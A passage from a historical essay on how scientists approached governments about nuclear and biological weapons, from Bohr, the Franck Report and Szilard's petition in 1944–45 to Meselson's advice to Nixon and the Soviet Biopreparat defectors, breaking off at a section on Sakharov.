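Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would make the meeting fail, and Aaserud calls it a disaster. Churchill was preparing for the Normandy landings and spent much of the meeting arguing with his scientific adviser Lord Cherwell, formerly F. A. Lindemann, whom Szilard had approached about secrecy in 1935. Six days later Bohr (1944) tried to repair the damage in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, in which he passed on Roosevelt's message and wrote of a coming competition and the problem of control. But if Churchill had missed Bohr's point in the meeting,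 the letter would not have made it clear, because it did not mention the Soviet Union and placed Bohr's hope for the future above all in friendship between Britain and America.

Roosevelt gave Bohr a long and friendly hearing on 26 August and promised to raise his ideas with Churchill. The physicist John Wheeler, interviewed in *The art of science* (2011), remembered Bohr saying that he had put the problem to the president "as man to man". Bohr followed up on 7 September with a letter, which a Soviet physics journal later printed in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985). In it he suggested scientists who had known each other before the war might help prepare the ground for an agreement. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* in 1964 that this note may have had unhappy consequences. Bohr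 was offering personal contact with Soviet physicists to leaders who worried about leaks to them.

### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Churchill and Roosevelt discussed the bomb at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, on 19 September and initialled an aide-mémoire, a short record of their conversation. They rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the project, according to the text reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). They agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan "after mature consideration", and that their governments would keep working together after the war. They also ordered enquiries about Bohr and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

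Oppenheimer thought the two men had completely misunderstood the proposal. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin, rather than an announcement to the world, which he thought should wait until the two leaders' governments had reached an understanding and the bomb existed. Bohr's writing was partly responsible for the confusion, since the passages he later published from the July memorandum do not name the Soviet Union either.

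Churchill went further in a letter to Cherwell, writing that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least shown that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Aaserud attributes the suspicion mainly to Kapitza's letter and partly to Bohr's talk with Frankfurter. It was unfair to suspect Bohr over the letter, since Churchill's own secret service had helped to write the reply. The concern about Frankfurter had some basis, because Bohr had discussed the secret bomb project with him even though he had no clearance.

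On 22 September Roosevelt called in Vannevar Bush and asked whether Bohr was trusted and how Frankfurter had learned of the project. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, recorded that he and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr. But Bush too misunderstood the proposal, believing that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, the use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by Britain and America alone. The last was close to the opposite of what Bohr was proposing. Bush did not recognise that he shared much of Bohr's concern. He feared that too close an arrangement with Britain would damage relations with the Soviet Union, but with Cherwell in the room he did not say so. The next day he and Groves agreed that there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work, as Bush told his deputy, James Conant, in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

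The suspicion faded, but by Oppenheimer's account it had ended Bohr's communication with Roosevelt. Bohr also wanted to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but never did. Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, perhaps without having read the second memorandum. His officials then found they had no authenticated copy of the aide-mémoire, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. The covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, appears in the official American edition with the text, but a row of dots replaces the paragraph about Bohr.

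### Szilard visits Byrnes

In 1945 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made three attempts to influence the decision on using the bomb. Szilard took part in all of them.

| | Visit to Byrnes | Franck Report | July petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | The White House appointments office | Arthur Compton, head of the Chicago project | Compton, then the Army |
| Intended reader | Roosevelt, then Truman | Stimson | Truman |
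| Furthest point reached | James Byrnes, 28 May | Stimson's advisory committee, 21 June | Stimson's office, 1 August |
| Delay | Nine weeks from Einstein's introduction | Ten days from completion | Fifteen days from the final text |
| Outcome | Byrnes disagreed | The committee kept to its advice | Officials filed it |

Szilard again turned first to Einstein, who this time wrote in his letter of introduction that secrecy prevented Szilard from telling him what the matter was. Eleanor Roosevelt arranged an appointment for May, but the president died before then. Truman's appointments secretary sent Szilard to James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Byrnes then held no public office, but he represented Truman on the committee advising on the bomb and was about to become secretary of state. Szilard went with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, an assistant director at Chicago, and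 brought a memorandum he had written for Roosevelt about the danger of an atomic arms race with the Soviet Union.

Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought a show of the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in Eastern Europe. Byrnes also said, in Szilard's account, that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars, and that Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policy had made a bad impression on him.

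Szilard explained his warning in person to Byrnes, one of the men closest to the decision. Byrnes understood it but expected the bomb to have the opposite effect on Soviet behaviour, so better access would not have helped Szilard. The one factual point at issue was whether the Soviet Union could get enough uranium, and on that Byrnes had to weigh a visiting physicist's word against that of the general in charge. The general was wrong, since the Soviet Union found enough in its own territory and in the parts of Europe it occupied.

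After the war, Szilard asked for permission to write to Stalin, because the Logan Act forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments. He did not get it, so he published the letter as an article, *To Stalin*, together with the memorandum he had shown to Byrnes.

### The Franck Report

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, decided on 1 June 1945 to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a target of military significance. Compton briefed his staff in Chicago the next day. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, then chaired a committee of seven that finished a report on 11 June. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Rabinowitch wrote most of the report.

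In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) disclaimed any special authority on international policy. They wrote because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They argued that the United States could not keep itself safe alone through secrecy, control of uranium or a larger stockpile. Secrecy would fail within a few years because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union was too large to have no uranium of its own. A larger stockpile would not help because an enemy who feared falling behind would be more tempted to strike first.

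That left international control, which depended on trust. A country that secretly prepared such an indiscriminate weapon and released it without warning would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. Franck and his colleagues therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. America could still use it against Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

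They had a second argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, America should start it as late as possible, and even a demonstration would prove to other countries that a bomb worked. On that view, it was better to keep the weapon secret and build up a larger lead. This argument is hard to reconcile with their proposal for a demonstration, but in either case they advised against a surprise attack on a city.

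Franck and Compton took the report to Washington on 12 June. Stimson was not available, so Compton left it at his office with a covering note. By his own later account, he pointed out in the note that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

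Compton also sat on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, with Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. The panel reported on 16 June that scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb, and that its members were closer to those who wanted to save American lives by immediate military use. Some who held this view also thought that using the bomb would help to prevent future wars, which mattered more to them than abolishing one weapon. The panel concluded that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). Girlando adds that Truman's advisers feared a demonstration would do more harm than good if the bomb failed in front of Japanese observers. Nobody had tested a bomb when the panel met, and the Army expected to have very few that summer.

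Like Franck's committee, the panel said it had no special competence in political and military questions. But the panel was answering a question from officials, while Franck's committee had chosen its own. On 21 June the Interim Committee kept to its earlier advice, and Franck's group received no reply.

The panel did support part of what Bohr wanted. According to Oppenheimer, it recommended that the government talk to its allies about the future of atomic energy before firmly deciding to use the bomb, and the Interim Committee agreed that Truman should raise the subject with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. Truman told Stalin only that America had a powerful new weapon, and spoke to him without his own interpreter to keep the conversation casual. Oppenheimer thought this was "carrying casualness rather far".

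Officials released the Franck Report in 1946 with some passages inked out and others reworded. Franck and his colleagues had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censor changed that phrase to "considerations, merely, of military tactics".

### The July petition

Szilard now tried to show how many scientists objected. In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, he asked the president not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. He sent copies to colleagues at the project's sites in Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) argued that people were condemning Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and that the project's scientists would have less excuse if they said nothing. He had little hope of changing the decision, but he wanted their moral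 objection on record.

The final version, dated 17 July, was milder. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. Wigner, Bartky and the head of the biology division signed, as did many junior chemists and research assistants. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and Nickson signed.

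At Oak Ridge, 67 scientists also signed a petition. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller declined to circulate Szilard's petition after talking to Oppenheimer. Teller told Szilard that having worked on the bomb did not entitle scientists to decide how it was used, and that the best hope was to let the public know the facts.

Szilard gave the Chicago petition to Compton in a sealed envelope addressed to the president. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, on 24 July. Groves had it on 25 July, the day the Army issued the order to drop the first bomb as soon as weather permitted after about 3 August. He kept the petition for a week before sending it to Stimson's office. An official there later recorded that forwarding it would have served no useful purpose, since the government had already considered the question and the president was abroad. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it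 before Hiroshima.

Groves could defend much of this. The president was responsible for the decision, and a committee that included scientists had considered a demonstration and advised against it. Men were dying in the Pacific every day. The petition also spread knowledge of a secret military plan among people who did not need it. By the end of July, officials could even have argued that the petition's main condition had been met, because the Allies had published surrender terms on July 26 and the Japanese government had dismissed them. But the terms were not very detailed and did not address the fate of the emperor, which mattered most to Japan's leaders. None of this required Groves to hold the envelope for a week, since Truman could have read two pages and still made the same decision.

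Groves also had a personal quarrel with Szilard. On 4 July, while the petition was circulating, he wrote to Lord Cherwell about an earlier meeting with Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* interprets the letter as a search for grounds to act against Szilard. Officials later drew up two lists that graded the signatories as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that the lists were meant for reprisals, which is plausible, though the lists alone do not prove it.

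### The Chicago poll

Compton had meanwhile asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. About 250 people were eligible and 150 voted. Daniels (1945) explained in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups, who put the number of their choice in an envelope. He gave the date as Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. The vote probably took place on Thursday the 12th, since JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the first bomb test on 16 July.

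| How to use the new weapons against Japan | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In the way most effective militarily in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. A demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
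| 4. A public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Secrecy, and no use in this war | 3 | 2% |

People with opposing views could cite these figures. The three options that eventually allowed full military use received 87 per cent of the votes between them. But 85 per cent of voters chose something other than the first option, which was the closest to what the government did. Compton told Nichols that the second option was the clear favourite and matched his own preference.

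The dispute is over what voters understood by "a military demonstration in Japan". An official could say that Hiroshima was one, since it was a single bomb on a city with military installations and Japan could have surrendered before the next. A chemist with five minutes to vote might have pictured a naval base or an empty stretch of coast. Nobody asked voters what they had in mind. "Renewed opportunity for surrender" also suggests more time than the three days between Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The ballot had no option for publishing surrender terms first, so it did not measure support for the petition. The vote suggests that most of those who answered wanted Japan to have some kind of warning, and that few wanted to give up the bomb altogether.

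### The arms race that followed

Franck and colleagues predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to match the United States. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Girlando writes that American estimates had put the Soviets about ten years behind. He also cites estimates that spies inside the American project saved the Soviets at most two years. Even without espionage, then, the scientists' prediction would have been more accurate than the officials'. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device ten months later, although the United States still had many times more warheads in 1955.

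The Franck Report's other forecasts were less accurate. It predicted a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the one tested five weeks later was at least that powerful. The Chicago scientists were poorly informed about the weapon because of how Groves had divided the work. The report also argued that fear of retaliation would be a weak defence and that America might have to disperse its cities. No country has launched a nuclear attack on another since 1945, though it is hard to say how much of that is due to deterrence and how much to luck. Oppenheimer judged that Bohr had overestimated how easy large bomb programmes would become for other countries.

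The scientists correctly predicted an arms race but were partly wrong about what would start it. Franck's committee expected it to start with the first use or demonstration of the bomb. Stalin's government had restarted uranium research in 1942 and knew about the American project from its spies, so it was not waiting for proof that a bomb was possible. Hiroshima made Stalin speed up the work, but keeping the bomb hidden would probably not have caused the long delay that the committee hoped for.

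Soviet spying also weakens Churchill's reason for rejecting Bohr's proposal, because Churchill wanted to keep the project secret from Stalin, who already knew about it. Telling Stalin would have done less harm than Churchill thought, and saying nothing gave Stalin evidence that his allies were hiding a weapon from him. But Stalin's knowledge also weakens Bohr's case, because an offer to reveal the project's existence would have meant little to someone who had copies of its papers. Bohr would have had to rely on the promise of shared control, and Stalin would have had to open his country to inspectors in return.

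The United States proposed international control to the United Nations in 1946, and the negotiations failed. Bohr's supporters can argue that the offer came too late, as he had warned, because the United States had already used the bomb and was still building more. Anderson never accepted that his government had been right to ignore Bohr's advice. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, wrote that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope" that an earlier approach would have worked. He still thought the United States should have tried it, because the attempt might have ended Americans' faith in secrecy.

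## Biologists and germ weapons, 1939 to 1992

The physicists who tried to restrain the atomic bomb in 1944 and 1945 changed very little. Biologists who went privately to governments about germ weapons had more effect. Frederick Banting and two bacteriologists at Columbia University helped start wartime programmes, and Matthew Meselson helped end the American one. Yuri Ovchinnikov encouraged Soviet leaders to expand their programme, which two defectors exposed.

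In 1939 a biologist could recommend germ weapons without asking his government to break the law. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits using poison gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war. But as Meselson (1969) explained in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, the protocol does not stop a country from researching, testing or producing these weapons, or from using them in reprisal.

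### Banting in Ottawa and London

Banting, the Canadian Nobel laureate known for discovering insulin, could warn his government directly because he sat on the National Research Council, which advised it on science. In 1937 he warned the council's president, Major-General Andrew McNaughton, a former head of the army, about bacterial warfare, and he kept writing memoranda about it after the war began. In September 1939, according to Legion Magazine, he led a mission to England to discuss research sharing with senior officials, who at first gave him a mixed reception.

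Accounts differ over how aggressive his request was. Legion Magazine, which draws on the historian Donald Avery, reports that he argued for defences and for a weapon to deter an enemy by threatening retaliation. According to a book quoted in Press for Conversion! (2002), a Canadian campaign magazine, he wanted total war against the German population with bacteriological weapons, out of an "obsessive belief" that Germany threatened civilisation. He may have held both views, since a weapon deters an enemy only if its owner seems ready to use it.

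In either version, Banting was reasoning from what he feared Germany would do rather than from knowledge of German laboratories. His fear was understandable, since he had been an army medical officer in the First World War, when Germany introduced poison gas on a large scale. But after 1945 Allied investigators found that Germany had done only limited research and that Hitler had forbidden offensive work. Japan had a large programme, which killed thousands of people in China. The Soviet Union had started one in about 1928, as Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. In 1939 the best public evidence of a foreign germ weapon concerned the Soviet Union. Marshal Voroshilov had announced in February 1938 that his country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germ weapons if its enemies did, and Western newspapers had reported the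 speech.

Banting died in February 1941, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Banting, Sir Frederick Grant*, but the wartime research, then in its early stages, continued. In *Glasnost At Home*, a review of a history of that research, Lawrence Jackson calls Canada a world leader in wartime germ-warfare research. The long secrecy misled even the government's own diplomats. In March 1970 the Canadian ambassador to the United Nations falsely told a disarmament conference that Canada had never possessed biological weapons. Jackson thinks the ambassador probably believed it.

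### The report from Columbia

Early in 1942, the Columbia bacteriologists Theodor Rosebury and Elvin Kabat decided to tell the American government what they thought about bacterial warfare. They wrote a 40,000-word paper, according to TIME's *Death in Convenient Bottles*, and gave it to officials instead of publishing it. They had no access to secret information, so they could work out what published science made possible but not how far Germany or Japan had got.

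The government hired both men, but it had taken up the subject before they wrote. An official chronology held by the University of Oxford shows that Army planners asked for advice on biological warfare on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. In 1941 Stimson asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the question. In August 1942 the government set up an agency for biological warfare, the War Research Service, according to another extract in the Oxford collection. The report probably did more to get the two men hired than to start the programme. Officials gained their expertise, but two of the people best able to judge the subject could no longer do so from outside.

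Rosebury became a project chief at Camp Detrick, the Army's laboratory in Maryland. He and Kabat told the government first and published their report five years later, in 1947. Some biologists would follow the same order in the twenty-first century. TIME also reported that a book on the wartime research by Rosebury's team had been published. Some of this material was still harmful despite the delay. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet programme benefited after the war from two of Rosebury's books.

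### Meselson and Kissinger

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was already famous for an experiment showing how DNA copies itself when he began to work on arms control. He says in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that his colleague Paul Doty brought him to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he spent the summer of 1963. By his account, an officer at the Army's laboratory, by then called Fort Detrick, told him that germ weapons were attractive because they would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a good reason for the United States to discourage them, because it already had nuclear weapons and a cheap alternative would mainly help countries that did not.

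Meselson worked publicly as well as privately. He encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, and on 30 April 1969 he testified at the U.S. Senate's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969) hearing. He also knew Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who had become President Nixon's national security adviser that January. The Meselson CBW Archive's *1969*, a list of his letters from that year, shows that he turned down a job in the new administration. In June Kissinger thanked him for a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, a new novel about a deadly microbe. In July Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff wrote to him about a proposed paper on the Geneva Protocol.

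People have exaggerated the closeness of Meselson's friendship with Kissinger and its part in events. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says that Nixon asked Kissinger to look into the subject and that Kissinger happened to run into Meselson at an airport. They may well have met there, but the letters show steadier contact. After Nixon's announcement in November, the *New York Times* called Meselson a close friend and neighbour of Kissinger's. Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger that he would be very glad if this were true, but that he did not even know where in Cambridge Kissinger had lived.

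Meselson circulated his paper privately that September. He argued that American nuclear forces already deterred a strategic attack, so the United States would lose nothing by promising not to use lethal germ weapons first. In his view, its main interest was to keep other countries from acquiring them, and a binding treaty would do this better than a statement of policy. Much of the paper was about chemical weapons, especially the tear gas that American forces were using in Vietnam. He thought its routine use was weakening a simple rule, "no gas", that both sides in a war could understand.

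Meselson had asked only that the United States ratify the Geneva Protocol, which would still have allowed it to keep germ weapons for reprisal. On 25 November 1969 Nixon went further, giving up the weapons altogether and limiting biological research to defence. The Nixon Foundation overstates this when it writes that the United States would stop all research. Nixon also renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons and promised to send the Protocol to the Senate.

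### How much did Meselson change?

The official review began before Meselson wrote his paper. The White House memorandum that ordered the review dates from 28 May, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that officials from several departments then prepared a long study, which Kissinger's staff cut to ten pages. The American ambassador to the United Nations was also pressing Kissinger for a decision to ratify the Protocol. Guhin had written to Meselson about the paper in advance, so it was closer to invited advice than Szilard's approaches to Washington.

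Many officials also doubted that germ weapons were worth having. Their effects took days to appear and were hard to predict, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need for another way to destroy a city. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, favoured giving them up, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to retaliate. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, secret American trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a large scale, and Nixon may have wanted poorer countries to believe they could not. *Biological warfare* also lists criticism of American herbicides in Vietnam as a likely factor in the decision, because ending the germ programme would have answered some of that criticism with little loss of military strength.

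Meselson's arguments and the Pentagon's doubts are hard to separate, because the people involved knew one another. Meselson corresponded with Han Swyter, who was leaving the Office of the Secretary of Defense that spring and spoke at a scientific symposium on the subject in the autumn. In August the organiser of another conference reported its discussions to Kissinger. In a later interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Meselson himself stressed the logic of the official memorandum and said that Nixon had little hesitation once the question reached him.

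The timing suggests that Meselson's paper wasn't decisive. He had asked the United States in September 1969 to ratify the Protocol, but it did not do so until 1975, partly because of the dispute over tear gas and herbicides. He kept writing to the White House about it, and Kissinger (1972), addressing him as "Dear Matt", thanked him for a thought-provoking letter but made no commitment. By then Nixon had already taken the larger step of ending the germ programme, within weeks of receiving the review. Meselson's paper was mainly about the treaty, though he may have recommended ending the programme in conversation.

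Nixon's announcement had not settled whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, and Meselson probably had more influence on this smaller question. On 20 January 1970 he sent Kissinger a second paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* In the covering letter, Meselson (1970) wrote that he hoped it would help "the current discussions", and he recommended treating toxins as biological weapons. Nixon did so less than a month later. Statecraft attributes the decision to "one man", which is probably too strong, since officials were already debating the question and Meselson sent his paper to several of them. But the question was narrow and depended on biology, and few people in the White House could have written that paper.

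### Ovchinnikov's appeal to the Soviet leadership

The American renunciation led to a treaty. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It has no provision for inspections. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed.

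Zilinskas credits much of that expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, at 36. He had joined the Communist Party at 28, and in the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Ovchinnikov later recalled reading about American success in isolating genes and hearing that Congress had voted $10 million for genetics. Zilinskas infers that Ovchinnikov saw the military as the quickest source of money to catch up, and thought he could win its support by arguing that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering in weapons.

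The appeal is known only from hearsay. Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue that new biological techniques were vital to national defence. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends at the Academy. They told him that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on one that a physicist sent to Stalin in 1938 about nuclear weapons. The 1938 date is almost certainly wrong, because chemists did not discover fission until December of that year. Georgy Flyorov's letter of 1942 is a more likely model.

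Several of Ovchinnikov's former colleagues told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to gain power and direct money to scientists he favoured. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure he did. The policy that followed fits the story, because in 1974 the government also issued a public decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

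But these witnesses had a reason to emphasise Ovchinnikov's role. He died in 1988, and it may have suited people who had spent their careers on illegal weapons to blame a dead academician. The director of the institute now named after him gives him just as much credit, but describes him as a patriot who convinced the leadership of the need for "biosecurity". Both accounts attribute the decision to one persuasive man, although others had to approve it.

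In his own account of Soviet decision-making, Zilinskas gives more weight to the military. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, usually left decisions about weapons to the defence ministry, where the General Staff made them. General Yefim Smirnov had directed the germ programme since 1954 and was defending it against officers who thought it ineffective and unnecessary now that the country had nuclear weapons. Ovchinnikov gave him a new argument for the programme. Without Ovchinnikov, the Soviet Union would probably have kept its old programme but might not have rebuilt it around genetics so soon.

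The Soviet leadership created a new organisation, Biopreparat, to do much of the work under civilian cover. Zilinskas dates the secret order to 1971, and the organisation formally came into being in April 1974. According to Leitenberg, the programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including the military and agricultural institutes. Very few people were cleared to know about the programme, because it broke a treaty the government had signed, and so very few could object to it. Even in the General Staff, most officers could not have asked whether the technical claims were sound or whether the American threat existed.

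The claim about the rival was false, because the United States had ended its offensive programme, but Soviet leaders had reasons to doubt this. The KGB told scientists that American germ weapons research continued, and military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win funds. When a Soviet delegation toured former American facilities in August 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence officer, writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that the Soviet Union did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up their weapons, and regarded the treaty as a "worthless piece of paper".

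The US government had itself been spreading the false claim. Since 1965 the FBI and the Army had been sending the Soviet Union misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, according to Leitenberg, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons programme. Kissinger's staff and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

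Leitenberg concludes from interviews that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision, and he found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he has seen. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, and there is little reason to expect officials to discuss an intelligence report fifteen years after acting on it. The false reports arrived while Soviet leaders were deciding, and they supported what Ovchinnikov and Smirnov wanted those leaders to believe.

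The technical claim proved partly right. Soviet scientists did apply genetic engineering to weapons research, but Leitenberg writes that in 1990, almost twenty years after the decision, the weapons in the Soviet stockpile still contained only unmodified strains.

### Pasechnik reports to Britain

Western governments had suspected the Soviet programme since 1979, when people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson was among the scientists who found this explanation plausible in the 1980s, but a team he led to the city in 1992 concluded that the anthrax had come from the laboratory. Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, said in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that there were considerable worries about Soviet compliance, but that others were very sceptical of them.

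They had reason to be doubtful. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgement that American intelligence from the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value" and improved only a little in the 1980s. The intelligence did not reveal what Biopreparat was for.

In 1974, the Soviet defence ministry offered Pasechnik the chance to run his own biotechnology institute, according to The Guardian (2001). He defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the Biopreparat system, according to the National Security Archive. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Leitenberg, his co-author on a history of the programme, agrees with the Archive. Pasechnik was a whistleblower as well as a defector, because he was revealing a breach of a treaty. Reporting the breach to his own government would have been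 pointless, because that government was responsible for it.

British and American officials both questioned Pasechnik. They could compare his account with what they already suspected, but a single defector may exaggerate to please his hosts or be working for the other side. The two governments believed him enough to act, and in mid-March 1990 they jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Over the next sixteen months they raised it with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* credits Pasechnik with prompting President Bush and Margaret Thatcher to take the matter up.

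Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Leitenberg writes that Gorbachev's colleagues had been discussing it under the name "Special Problems" since November 1986. They had considered destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. Gorbachev's denials to Bush and Thatcher therefore could not be used to check Pasechnik's account, and the West needed to see the laboratories.

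In January 1991 a British and American team that included Davis visited several of the sites. Their hosts obstructed the inspection, but the team left convinced that the sites had an offensive purpose. In December a delegation from Moscow visited the United States in return. It included Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, who had helped host the Western team. Alibek found no evidence that the Americans were making biological weapons. According to a review of his memoir in The New York Review of Books, his superior had told him to bring back such evidence whatever he saw.

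### Alibek's evidence and its limits

Alibek resigned in 1992 and fled to the United States. He writes in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he gave American officials "their first comprehensive picture" of Biopreparat's work. He had helped to manage the whole organisation, so he could describe much more of it than Pasechnik, who had run one institute. But Alibek was not the first to reveal its scale, since the British and American governments had protested about the programme two years before he defected.

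*Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) reports that Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's revelations. Alibek's confirmation is stronger evidence because he could not have copied his account from a newspaper. The British press did not name Pasechnik until January 1993, when The Spectator (1993) reported that he had worked with MI6. The evidence is still imperfect, because Alibek had dealt with the inspectors and knew what interested them.

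The strongest confirmation came in 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. He also conceded that weapons research had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September, after more defections, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its military biological facilities. The Politburo papers, which researchers obtained in 2006, confirmed that the political leadership had known about the violation. So the defectors were right that the programme existed, was very large, and used Biopreparat's civilian status as a cover.

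Some of Alibek's other claims are doubtful. He said that the Soviet Union had prepared intercontinental missiles to carry biological weapons, but Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead. The delivery systems Leitenberg did find could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and their likely targets were in Europe and China. Scientists have also questioned Alibek's most alarming claims about what Soviet genetic engineers had achieved.

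He also warned that Soviet expertise might spread. Thomas Monath, a former biodefence specialist for the US Army, told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that Alibek had provided the first information about possible proliferation to Iran and Iraq. Leitenberg concludes that virtually no proliferation took place, though he credits Western aid with converting many of the laboratories to civilian work. Alibek's warning may have helped prevent some proliferation if it helped win support for that aid.

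According to the Los Angeles Times, Alibek became one of the most important voices in American decisions to spend billions of dollars on defences against biological attack. He later had a business interest in the same field. Others had confirmed most of his account of Biopreparat, but his business interest was a reason for officials to check his newer claims about terrorists and foreign states separately.

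Alibek's rank also limited what he could know. Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the General Staff planned to use the weapons, and often relied on what military colleagues told them. Alibek could therefore speak with much more authority about the laboratories than about missiles and war plans. The records that might settle those questions remain secret. Negotiations over access to Russia's military laboratories broke down in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

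## Weapons scientists write to Cold War leaders, 1958 to 1988

Pasechnik and Alibek had to leave their country before they could act on what they knew. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who contributed key ideas to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried to change Soviet policy from inside the weapons programme. Few scientists have had better standing with a government. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences at 32 and received the title Hero of Socialist Labour three times, the most the law allowed. He had nothing to gain from his appeals, which asked the government to do less of the work it rewarded him for. In the 1980s the American physicist Edward Teller and four Chinese weapons scientists also wrote to their leaders, but they favoured research that they or their colleagues might carry out.

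### Sakharov counts the victims of nuclear testing

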